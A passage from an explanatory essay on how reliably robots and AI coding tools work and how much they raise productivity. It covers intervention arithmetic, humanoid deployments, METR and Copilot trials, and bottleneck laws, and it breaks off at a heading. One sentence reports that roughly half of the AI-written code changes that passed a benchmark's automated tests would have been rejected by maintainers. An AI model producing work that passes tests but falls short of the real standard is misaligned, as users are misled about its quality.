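Robots face the same condition, but a large part of the cost is usually the time of the person who has to step in. Take a robot that moves 100 items an hour and succeeds with 98 per cent of them. It fails twice an hour. If each intervention takes five minutes, the robot needs ten minutes of someone's time every hour, and one person can support six robots. At 99.9 per cent, it fails once in ten hours and needs half a minute per hour, so one person can support 120. In general,

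robots per person = 60 / (r × (1 − p) × m)

where r is the number of items per hour, p is the success rate and m is the number of minutes per intervention.

A rise of less than two percentage points in the success rate therefore cuts the supervision by a factor of 20. Either of these robots would probably get through a demonstration video of a few minutes without a mistake, but a customer paying for the supervisor would notice the difference between them within a day.

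The formula overstates how many robots one person can support, because it assumes that robots never fail at the same time. If failures come at random and some take longer to fix than others, a standard queueing calculation gives about 4.4 of the six robots working at any moment, with the rest waiting for help or receiving it. Travel also reduces the number one person can support. If the nearest helper has to drive to the robot and an intervention takes 30 minutes, the 99.9 per cent robot needs one person for every 20 machines instead of every 120. This favours warehouses, where many robots share a building, over private homes.

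Longer jobs are also harder to finish without a failure. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is p^n. In January 2026 the American company Figure showed its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, a sequence of 61 actions according to Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. The hypothetical rates below show how reliable each step must be in a sequence of that length.

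| Success rate per action | Chance of completing all 61 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4% |
| 98% | 29% |
| 99% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

On long jobs, the ability to recover from errors may matter as much as getting each step right the first time. A robot that succeeds with 98 per cent of its actions has a 29 per cent chance of completing all 61. If it also detects and repairs nine in ten of its failures, only 0.2 per cent of actions remain failures, and the chance rises to about 89 per cent. Coding agents gain in the same way when they run a test, read the error message and try again.

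### What robots have done at named sites

Most of the published results come from robot makers, who choose what to report. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic containers called totes. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO agreed to use Digit commercially at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. In November 2025 Agility announced that the robots there had moved more than 100,000 totes, an average of fewer than 300 per weekday. One robot moving 100 an hour would do that in under three hours. Agility did not report the hours worked, the number of robots or how often people had to intervene, so readers can't tell whether the robots were reliable but had little to do, or worked all day and were unreliable.

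Digit also works at a plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, belonging to the car-parts maker Schaeffler. When Schaeffler invested in Agility in November 2024, it said it would buy humanoids for use across its factories. The announcement gave no figures for the robots' output, hours or interventions. Schaeffler's decision to buy more is some evidence that the robots were useful, but it is weaker evidence than an order from a customer with no stake in Agility.

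Figure has released more about its work for BMW. Its second model, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Fox (2026) notes in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the robots handled more than 90,000 components, which went into over 30,000 vehicles. In its November 2025 account of the project, Figure reported about 1,250 hours of running time, which works out at about 72 parts an hour. It aimed to place at least 99 per cent of parts correctly per shift with no interventions, but did not say how many interventions there had been.

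If a robot handling 72 parts an hour placed exactly 99 per cent of them correctly, it would misplace about seven in a ten-hour shift. If each took a person five minutes to fix, one person could support about 17 robots. That would be a respectable result for a factory, but it assumes the robot exactly meets the company's standard, and the actual number of interventions could be much higher or lower. The robot also had a narrow job, moving the same few parts between the same places, which is much closer to what a conventional factory arm does than to running a coffee shop.

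In September 2026, Figure instead tested its technology in a variety of homes. It rented 30 in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its newer robot, Figure 03, controlled by a new model, Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, or fold a towel completely and place it in a basket. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

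Helix 2.5 completed 56 per cent of the tasks. Figure also trained a model of the same design on the same recordings of the three chores, but without first training it on the company's large collection of data on human behaviour. That model completed 9 per cent (Fox gives 8). Because everything else was the same, the gap is good evidence that the human data helped.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no training in those homes or with those toys, towels and bedding. It had been trained on the same chores in other places, so it might do much worse if an owner asked for a fourth chore.

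If a living room has 14 toys and each is an independent attempt, the p^n formula implies that a robot that puts away 84 per cent of toys will finish about 9 per cent of rooms, and one that puts away 96 per cent will finish about 56 per cent. These are not measured rates, because the real trials mixed three chores. But they show how a fairly modest improvement at each step can raise the success rate for the whole job sixfold, and why a robot with a 56 per cent success rate may be quite competent at most of what it does.

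The robot would still be a poor servant, because a household that gave it three chores a day would have to step in more than once a day on average. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted about four hours of footage. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026) gives times of about a minute and a half for one living room and over five minutes for four towels. Walking over to check a 90-second job uses up much of the time the robot saves. However, when the robot missed an object on its first attempt, it tried again from another angle without help, and long jobs need that kind of recovery.

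Figure designed, ran and scored the trials itself. Neither Fox nor 腾讯科技 breaks the 56 per cent down by chore, reports the number of attempts or separates safety interventions from unfinished work. That last distinction matters because a towel left on the floor and a robot about to fall on someone each count as one failure.

Robots are gaining new abilities faster than some experts expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 everyday challenges, such as opening a door with a key, and thought they would take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Completing a challenge shows that a robot can do the task, but a customer also needs to know how often it fails.

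### Whether robots will follow self-driving cars

Patel worried that robots would repeat the long delay between a convincing self-driving demonstration and a service people could use. Levine's answer was mainly about the consequences of errors. A parent might let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, he said, but nobody would let a child learn to drive alone. A child who breaks a dish can usually correct the mistake and learn from it.

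The history of driverless taxis fits that explanation fairly well. In 2015 a car from Google's project, which later became the company Waymo, carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public only in October 2020, in the Phoenix area, and expansion was slow even after that. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 and gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. In 2026 it added further cities, starting with Miami in January. Tesla started its own service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat.

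For most of that time the cars could already drive well under supervision, but the supervision was too expensive. A safety driver has to take over within a second or two, so each car needs its own, and a taxi with a safety driver saves no labour. A robot that drops a box can stop and wait five minutes for help, so one person can support several robots while they are still fairly unreliable. A stronger version of Levine's argument is therefore that robots can start earlier than cars, even if they make mistakes more often, because many of those mistakes can wait to be fixed.

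Driverless taxis eventually reached a similar arrangement. Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, said in 2023 that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and that it had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, one person could have supported 25 to 50 cars, so the company evidently kept extra staff for times when several cars needed help at once.

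Cruise also shows how a recovery can go wrong. In October 2023, another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software had misclassified this one. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. A robot that retries a failed grasp can likewise cause further harm if it has misidentified why the grasp failed.

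Levine accepted that some handling work is safety-critical, and there is quite a lot of it. Lifting a patient out of bed and carrying boiling water past a toddler both resemble driving, because a person is in danger throughout and the robot can't simply let go. Handing someone the wrong medicine is worse in one respect, because people may not notice the mistake for hours. Levine hopes robots will foresee such dangers without experiencing them by using common sense, which he thinks they can get from language models. That seems plausible for boiling water, but the dishwashing robot that rolled over a fallen plate and recorded it as clean failed to detect a mistake it had just made.

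How robots compare with cars depends more on the job than on the machine. Moving totes in an empty aisle is much easier to start with than driving, while caring for a frail person at home may be as hard as driving. A household contains both kinds of work, often in the same room. This makes Levine's five-year estimate for running a whole house harder to defend than his claim that useful robots could start soon.

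### When a robot may work without a fence

Factories have traditionally put fences around dangerous robots. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allows an employer to remove the fence if a risk assessment shows that people will be safe without it. The standard's 2025 revision describes two common ways to keep them safe: tracking the distance to nearby people and slowing or stopping the robot before it can reach them, or letting the robot touch people but limiting how hard. An earlier ISO document sets the limits for steady pressure at 140 newtons on a hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face.

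The assessment covers the whole job and not just the robot, because a gentle arm is no longer safe when it holds a knife. A general-purpose robot's selling point is that the owner can give it new jobs by instruction, but each new job may need a new assessment. ISO 13482, a separate 2014 standard for robots that serve people outside industry, likewise relies on the maker knowing what the robot is for.

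Balancing robots have a more basic problem, because both methods assume that a robot becomes safe when it stops. If a conventional arm loses power, its brakes hold it still, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so an emergency stop could make it fall and injure someone. Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms and stands 173 centimetres tall. If it toppled, it would release nearly 500 joules, about as much as a 25-kilogram sack dropped from just under two metres.

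In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Such a standard has to specify what a robot should do instead of cutting its power, such as whether it should crouch first, and how far away people must be in case it falls. Without agreed rules, a factory that wants these robots to work among its staff has to make the safety case largely by itself. Companies usually keep the robots and staff apart, as GXO has done with Digit. A pair of arms on a heavy wheeled base can stop where it is without falling.

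## Productivity on a single task

Whether a task is worth handing to an AI tool depends partly on how much time that saves. The time saved is hard to measure because nobody observes how long the same person would have taken to do the same task without the tool.

Comparing the tasks that programmers do with AI and the ones they do without it doesn't help much. They pick AI for the tasks they think it will do well, so the two sets of tasks differ from the start. A randomised trial takes the choice away. Researchers toss a coin, in effect, to decide which tasks (or which people) get the tool, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. The usual result is the percentage change in average time:

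change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A result of −50 per cent means that tasks took half as long. Some trials instead count the tasks finished per week, which gives a different percentage for the same change in speed. Halving the time per task doubles the number finished, an increase of 100 per cent, while finishing 26 per cent more tasks a week corresponds to about 21 per cent less time on each. Researchers also report a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with their data. If the interval includes zero, the tool may have made no difference.

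Surveying developers is much cheaper, but they have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, because they almost never do the same task both ways. They may also be reporting how much faster they work rather than how much more value they produce. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be honest. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but the dashboard may not have been worth two days of work.

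### The Copilot trials

Peng and colleagues published the best-known early trial in 2023. They recruited 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them GitHub's Copilot, then a code-completion tool. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 per cent less than the 161 minutes the others took. The confidence interval for the reduction was 21 to 89 per cent.

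That is a large effect, but the task suited the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the programmers could see the tests their server had to pass, and that Copilot's training data probably contained many similar servers. Programmers rarely spend a whole working day writing a small standard program from scratch. Another trial with a set task, by Paradis and colleagues, found a 21 per cent reduction in completion time.

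*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses later trials of Copilot on ordinary work at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group of developers could use Copilot for some months while the rest could not. The manufacturer gave it to everyone within about six weeks, but randomised which teams got it first. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

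| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests per week | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | Jul–Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept–Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

(The combined analysis covers slightly fewer developers than the three samples add up to.)

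Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. The combined estimate weights each trial by its precision, which gives Microsoft about 64 per cent of the weight and the manufacturer, despite its large sample, only 6 per cent. The 26 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the trial at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and employs two of the paper's six authors. The version in *Management Science* keeps the combined figure and adds that results vary across the experiments.

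The intervals are wide partly because many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5 per cent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the company had to send two reminders in February 2023 to raise the share above 40 per cent. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate Copilot's effect on those who used it. If an invited group finishes 10 per cent more work and has 40 percentage points more Copilot users, those users must finish about 25 per cent more, assuming the invitation changed nothing except who used Copilot.

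Accenture abandoned a fourth trial after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants, and nobody knows exactly who in it used Copilot. A rough analysis suggests that pull requests fell, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate from 26 to 21 per cent.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat higher share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of code that compiled successfully fell by 17 per cent. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained more, whereas Daniotti and colleagues found that only experienced developers' output clearly rose on GitHub. Cui and colleagues have the stronger design because they used random assignment and Daniotti and colleagues did not, but they studied an older tool, and their finding on experience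 comes from a single company.

Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted one. Three years later, METR had the same problem, but much worse.

### METR's 2025 trial

Pull requests are an imperfect measure because a developer can split the same work into more of them. Becker and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before random assignment and then measuring how long it took.

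The 16 developers in METR's study knew their projects unusually well. On average, they had worked on the projects for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tools they liked. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for coding in early 2025.

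With AI allowed, tasks took 19 per cent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, but developers would expect it to take 76 and afterwards estimate that it had taken 80. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent, even though METR had described the study's design to them and offered money for accurate forecasts.

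The developers also reported their own times, but it is much easier to note how long a task took than to estimate how long it would have taken under other conditions, and METR had screen recordings as a check. The small sample matters less than it might because each developer worked under both conditions, but 16 people is still few, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers knew their code so well that there was little for AI to speed up, and the projects were large, with high standards that nobody had fully written down. The AI's output was also often not good enough to keep. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and that they mostly used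 the agent interactively rather than leaving it to finish a task alone. Waiting for, reading and rejecting a suggestion can easily take longer than an expert would need to write the code.

As Becker and colleagues say, these results don't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The more lasting result is probably the gap between the effect perceived by the programmers and the measured effect, which was about 40 percentage points even though they had every opportunity to notice it.

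### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects that included smaller and less mature ones. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

- The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more.
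- The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

The apparent change from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster in under a year is large, but it may not be real. Both new confidence intervals include zero, and the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not. METR itself judged the data unreliable, and its reasons are more informative than the estimates.

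Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the people who expected most from it did not take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

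A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5 per cent on 60 of them and by 50 per cent on the other 40. Over all 100, AI would save 23 per cent. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 from the trial, AI would save only about 11 per cent on the remaining 70. The trial's estimate would then be less than half the saving over all 100 tasks, even with perfect random assignment.

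Measuring the time spent on each task had also become difficult, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no obvious way to divide the time between them. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speed-up and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful. The evidence isn't strong, because the developers in the first trial also liked AI while it was slowing them down, and people may prefer a tool because it makes the work less tiring.

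### Comparing one AI with another

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can still compare a new model with an old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes one such pilot. Each participant had eight hours to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

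Because everyone was set the same task, developers could not choose which tasks to submit. METR counted only active human time, which excluded the hours when an agent worked alone. However, the result covers only one task, and that task, making a program faster, suits an AI agent unusually well because the agent can time every attempt and keep the best. The 1.8 figure is the advantage of one model over another. It can't be combined with the earlier estimates to calculate the total benefit of AI, because those came from different people doing different work.

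METR has also estimated time savings without a comparison group. According to its index of research notes, METR researcher Amy Deng used 5,305 records of seven colleagues' Claude Code sessions to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) estimates that the agent cut the time spent on these tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but treats this as a soft upper bound because people give an agent the jobs where it helps most, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who finishes those jobs in one-eleventh of the time is therefore not producing eleven times as much.

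### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain most of the disagreement between the trials. Peng and colleagues measured a short, standard task in code that nobody had seen before. Becker and colleagues measured changes to large projects by people who knew them thoroughly. In that setting, a developer working by hand is fast, while an AI model has to infer unwritten conventions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes a consistent result from a study of 19 developers by Kumar and colleagues, which found that an agent's lack of such tacit knowledge was the main barrier to using it well. Both effects can be real, even for the same programmer in the same week.

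The tools called "AI" also changed considerably between these studies. Cui and colleagues studied code completion in 2022 and 2023. Becker and colleagues studied an early agent that people supervised closely, and METR's second trial covered the first months in which many developers let agents work alone. None of these results is a good guide to how much the agents of late 2026 help a programmer, and they probably understate it.

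Familiarity and tool generation explain only part of the variation in results, because the researchers also measured different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, of which a typical study used five. A tool could double the lines of code, raise the number of pull requests by a quarter and leave the time per task unchanged. Anthropic, for example, reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued from this that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled an individual researcher's productivity, a much smaller increase.

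For programmers working on their own tasks, code completion gave a modest gain on average, and early agents could slow down experts. Later agents probably speed up most people, but nobody has measured well by how much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that gains in coding only partly became gains in software output.

### Ten hours a week

The software company Atlassian asks developers each year how much time AI saves them. In 2024, 38 per cent reported saving any time, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* (2025), based on a survey of 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, put that share at 99 per cent, with 68 per cent reporting that they saved more than ten hours a week. In 2026, the share who reported saving ten hours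 or more fell to 26 per cent, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

The fall more likely reflects a change in what developers were comparing AI with than a collapse in its usefulness, since coding models improved a great deal between the two surveys and developers adopted agents in large numbers. A developer who has used AI for two years may no longer remember how long tasks took without it, and may instead compare this year's tools with last year's. Time spent correcting an agent's work may also have become more noticeable. The ten-hour cut-off exaggerates any shift, because someone who moves from eleven hours to nine drops out of the group. If Atlassian's sample or wording changed between the surveys, that could also account for part of the fall.

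The earlier figure is at least as doubtful. 68 per cent of respondents claimed to save more than ten hours a week, a quarter of a 40-hour week, in the same year that METR measured a slowdown among developers who felt faster. In METR's own survey, seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

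### What to measure when the tool is a robot

Robots are in some ways easier to test than language models. A camera can time each cycle, every part is nearly identical, and the results don't depend on self-reported speed. Time per item is the natural measure for a tool that a person operates, but it can be misleading when the machine works alone.

Suppose a worker assembles a part every 18 seconds, or 200 an hour. A robot makes 140 an hour and needs ten minutes of human help each hour. It is 30 per cent slower, but uses about four seconds of human time per part instead of 18. Whether the robot is worthwhile depends on its cost and whether the factory can accept the lower output. METR followed the same reasoning when it switched to counting active human time once agents could run by themselves.

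A useful robot trial would therefore report good parts per hour over whole shifts, including stoppages, and the minutes of human help. Few companies publish either. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours across all sites, and that the company gives their accuracy at GXO's warehouse as about 98 per cent "while on-task". That figure presumably leaves out the time when a robot is stopped, which is when a customer loses most. Agility lists three robots at the warehouse but has still not published their hourly output or how often people intervene.

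The same source reports one trial with a before-and-after comparison. PIABOT's G2 robot worked on a seat-belt component for eight hours, completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the cycle time from 18 seconds to 12.9. That raises output by about 40 per cent, from 200 parts an hour to about 279. The figures are fairly consistent, because 2,283 tasks at 12.9 seconds each take eight hours and eleven minutes, so the robot must have worked with almost no pause.

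Nexithon Technologies does not say who or what took 18 seconds. If it was a skilled worker, the result is impressive, because general-purpose robots are usually slower than people. If it was the same robot before some adjustments, the trial shows that engineers improved their robot, but a person might still be faster. A coding trial without a comparison group would have the same defect.

A shift without errors is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. When a machine makes no errors in n attempts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level and if errors are independent. For 2,283 attempts, that is 0.13 per cent, or one failure every 760 parts. At this robot's speed, it would fail about every two hours and 45 minutes, yet a robot with that failure rate would complete one eight-hour shift in 20 without an error. If each failure took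 five minutes to fix, one person could look after about 33 such robots, which would be good. But a factory planning to run them unattended overnight would want a trial lasting weeks.

Productivity figures account for errors only if somebody checks for them. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. A robot's maker may likewise count a seat-belt part as done when it reaches the tray, while the customer cares whether it passes inspection. Nexithon Technologies gives both kinds of figure for Aitu's sewing robots, reporting that they succeed at separating pieces of fabric 97 per cent of the time and that more than 98 per cent of pieces meet quality standards. A 3 per cent failure rate would interrupt a fast line often, though how often depends on the line's speed and on whether the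 robot simply tries again.

When a factory makes the same seat-belt component millions of times, the alternative to a general-purpose robot is often a conventional machine built for that one job, not a human worker. That machine may be faster and more reliable than either a person or the robot. The robot's advantage would appear when the product changes and engineers would have to rebuild the conventional machine. A trial that runs one product for eight hours cannot show that advantage. A better trial would randomly assign shifts to people, a conventional machine and the robot, change the product several times, and count the hours each changeover takes.

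## Why faster tasks do not always mean more output

Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding only partly became gains in software output, because writing code is one step among several. People also have to decide what to build, and to review, test and release the code. A tool that speeds up the writing leaves those other steps as slow as before. The stage that limits how much the whole process finishes is called the bottleneck, and by 2026 it was often no longer the writing.

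### Speeding up one step

Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one step of a process. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any series of steps. If a share s of the total time goes on one step, and a tool makes that step k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a feature takes 100 days from idea to release, and coding takes 30 of them. A tool that doubles coding speed cuts the 30 days to 15, so the feature takes 85 days and the process is about 18 per cent faster. A tool that makes coding ten times as fast raises the gain to 37 per cent. Even if the code appeared instantly, the feature would still take 70 days, so the gain cannot exceed 43 per cent unless other steps get faster too.

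The formula assumes that the other steps stay the same, and they may not. Suppose review takes 20 of the remaining 70 days. If AI-written code is longer and less familiar, and review grows to 30 days, doubling the coding speed saves only five days. If review grows to 40 days, the feature takes longer than it did without AI. The formula can also underestimate the time saved, because AI can draft tests and investigate bug reports, and a prototype built in an afternoon may save weeks of argument about what to build.

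Amdahl's law concerns how long one feature takes. Teams work on many at once, and the slowest stage limits how much they finish each week. If a team can write 20 code changes a week but review only 12, it finishes 12, and a tool that doubles its writing speed doesn't raise that number. If a team writes 10 and can review 12, the same tool raises its output by 20 per cent, to 12.

### Unfinished work

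When programmers start more changes than the team can finish, the surplus waits. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little published in 1961, relates the size of the queue to the delay:

average time in progress = work in progress / completion rate

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes a team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress, so each change takes two weeks on average. If AI lets the team work on 40 changes at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. A modest imbalance is enough to cause this. If the team starts 14 changes a week and finishes 10, the number in progress grows from 20 to 40 in five weeks.

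The law relates averages in a steady process, and it doesn't explain why the team finishes only 10. But long waits can lower the completion rate. While a change waits, other programmers keep altering the project, so after a month the change is more likely to conflict with their work, and the person who asked for it has forgotten some of the details.

Toyota dealt with the same problem in its factories after the Second World War by having each station make parts only when the next station needed them. Software teams later borrowed the idea and limited their unfinished work. Unfinished work is easier to notice in a factory, where a manager can see half-finished car doors stacked on the floor, than in software, where forty open pull requests take up no space.

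### What DORA's surveys found

DORA, a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018, ran an annual survey of software teams for more than a decade. It measures throughput by how often and how quickly teams release changes, and how quickly they recover from a failed release. It measures instability by how often releases need urgent repair or lead to unplanned rework.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) estimated that every 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent less throughput and 7.2 per cent more instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. People who had adopted AI more heavily now reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput was "starting to inch up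 first", because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

These comparisons are between people who answered a questionnaire once, so better teams may simply have adopted AI more eagerly. DORA's 2025 measure of adoption also combines how much people relied on AI, how often they used it and how far they trusted its output. People trust a tool more when it works well for them, so good results could raise the adoption score even if adoption didn't cause them. That may inflate the gain in throughput. The increase in instability is harder to explain this way, since people whose releases kept failing would presumably trust AI less. The 2025 finding on instability is therefore probably more reliable than the one on throughput.

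Gene Kim, one of DORA's founders, describes a pilot at Adidas in the foreword to the 2025 report. Teams that could test and release their work independently had productivity gains of 20 to 30 per cent. Teams whose software was tied closely to the company's central business systems, and therefore waited longer for results, gained little or nothing. The pilot was not a controlled trial, but the difference between the teams is what we would expect if the slow stage came after the coding.

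According to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run its survey or publish its annual report in 2026. An annual survey had already become a slow way to track AI tools. In an interview, the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins notes that 61 per cent of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an agent (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*). DORA's results therefore mostly describe people using coding assistants.

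### What CircleCI's records show

Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell tools for testing, releasing or measuring software. Circei runs one of these companies, Waydev, and advises readers to discount their claims, including Waydev's. Google's DORA also had some commercial interest, since Google sells coding assistants and the cloud services that software runs on.

CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code, has some of the best data. It calls each automated procedure a workflow. Programmers usually develop a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the project, and then merge it into the main branch, the shared version the company releases from. Runs on feature branches therefore reflect work in progress, while runs on the main branch roughly reflect finished work.

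CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows from four weeks of September 2025. It leaves out projects with a single contributor and workflows that ran fewer than five times. Compared with a year earlier, daily runs changed as follows:

| Teams, by number of runs | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile | +49% | +1% |
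| 95th percentile | +85% | +26% |

Runs on the main branch also failed more often. Only 70.8 per cent succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. For a team that makes five changes a day, a fall in the success rate from 90 to 70 per cent means three failures every two days instead of one.

CircleCI repeated the analysis with more than 22 million workflows from August 2026. The number of workflows active on a typical day had risen since the first quarter by 40 per cent on feature branches and 17 per cent on main branches. The median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter. The busiest 5 per cent ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier.

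CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit, concludes that most teams still aren't shipping faster. That fits the unchanged median, but the 17 per cent matters too. If more main-branch workflows are active and the typical one runs as often as before, total finished work has probably risen, unless CircleCI merely gained customers. DX reports that pull requests have also grown longer, so the same number of merges may deliver somewhat more. Saying that unfinished work is growing faster than finished work is therefore safer than saying that output has stalled.

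The blog post *More code, less delivery* objects that the September figures count workflow runs, not releases, and that the average run among the top 5 per cent lasted six seconds, too short for most real builds or tests. It also suggests that one team may distort the averages, because it ran about 136,000 workflows a day, 13 per cent of all the runs in the data. CircleCI's headline figure, a 59 per cent rise in average throughput, is therefore a poor guide to the typical team, whose runs across all branches rose by 4 per cent.

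The widening gap between the top 5 per cent and the median is also a little doubtful. The second-quarter update to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) gives first-quarter rates on the main branch of 13.4 runs a day for the top 5 per cent and 1.7 for the median, but the annual report gives the same numbers for all branches together. One of the labels is probably wrong, which would undermine the reported rise in the ratio from eight to nine, though not the later rise to 10.4.

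CircleCI gains if its customers believe that testing is their bottleneck, and its reports end by promoting products that speed up testing. *The delivery gap is the strategy gap*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, welcomes the results as confirmation of what the firm had been telling clients for over a year. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros AI, another vendor, reports that AI assistants brought 98 per cent more merged pull requests and 21 per cent more completed tasks, while company-level delivery stayed flat. The counts come from software logs, so these companies' interests are more likely to have biased the explanations than the numbers.

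### Open-source projects that adopted agents

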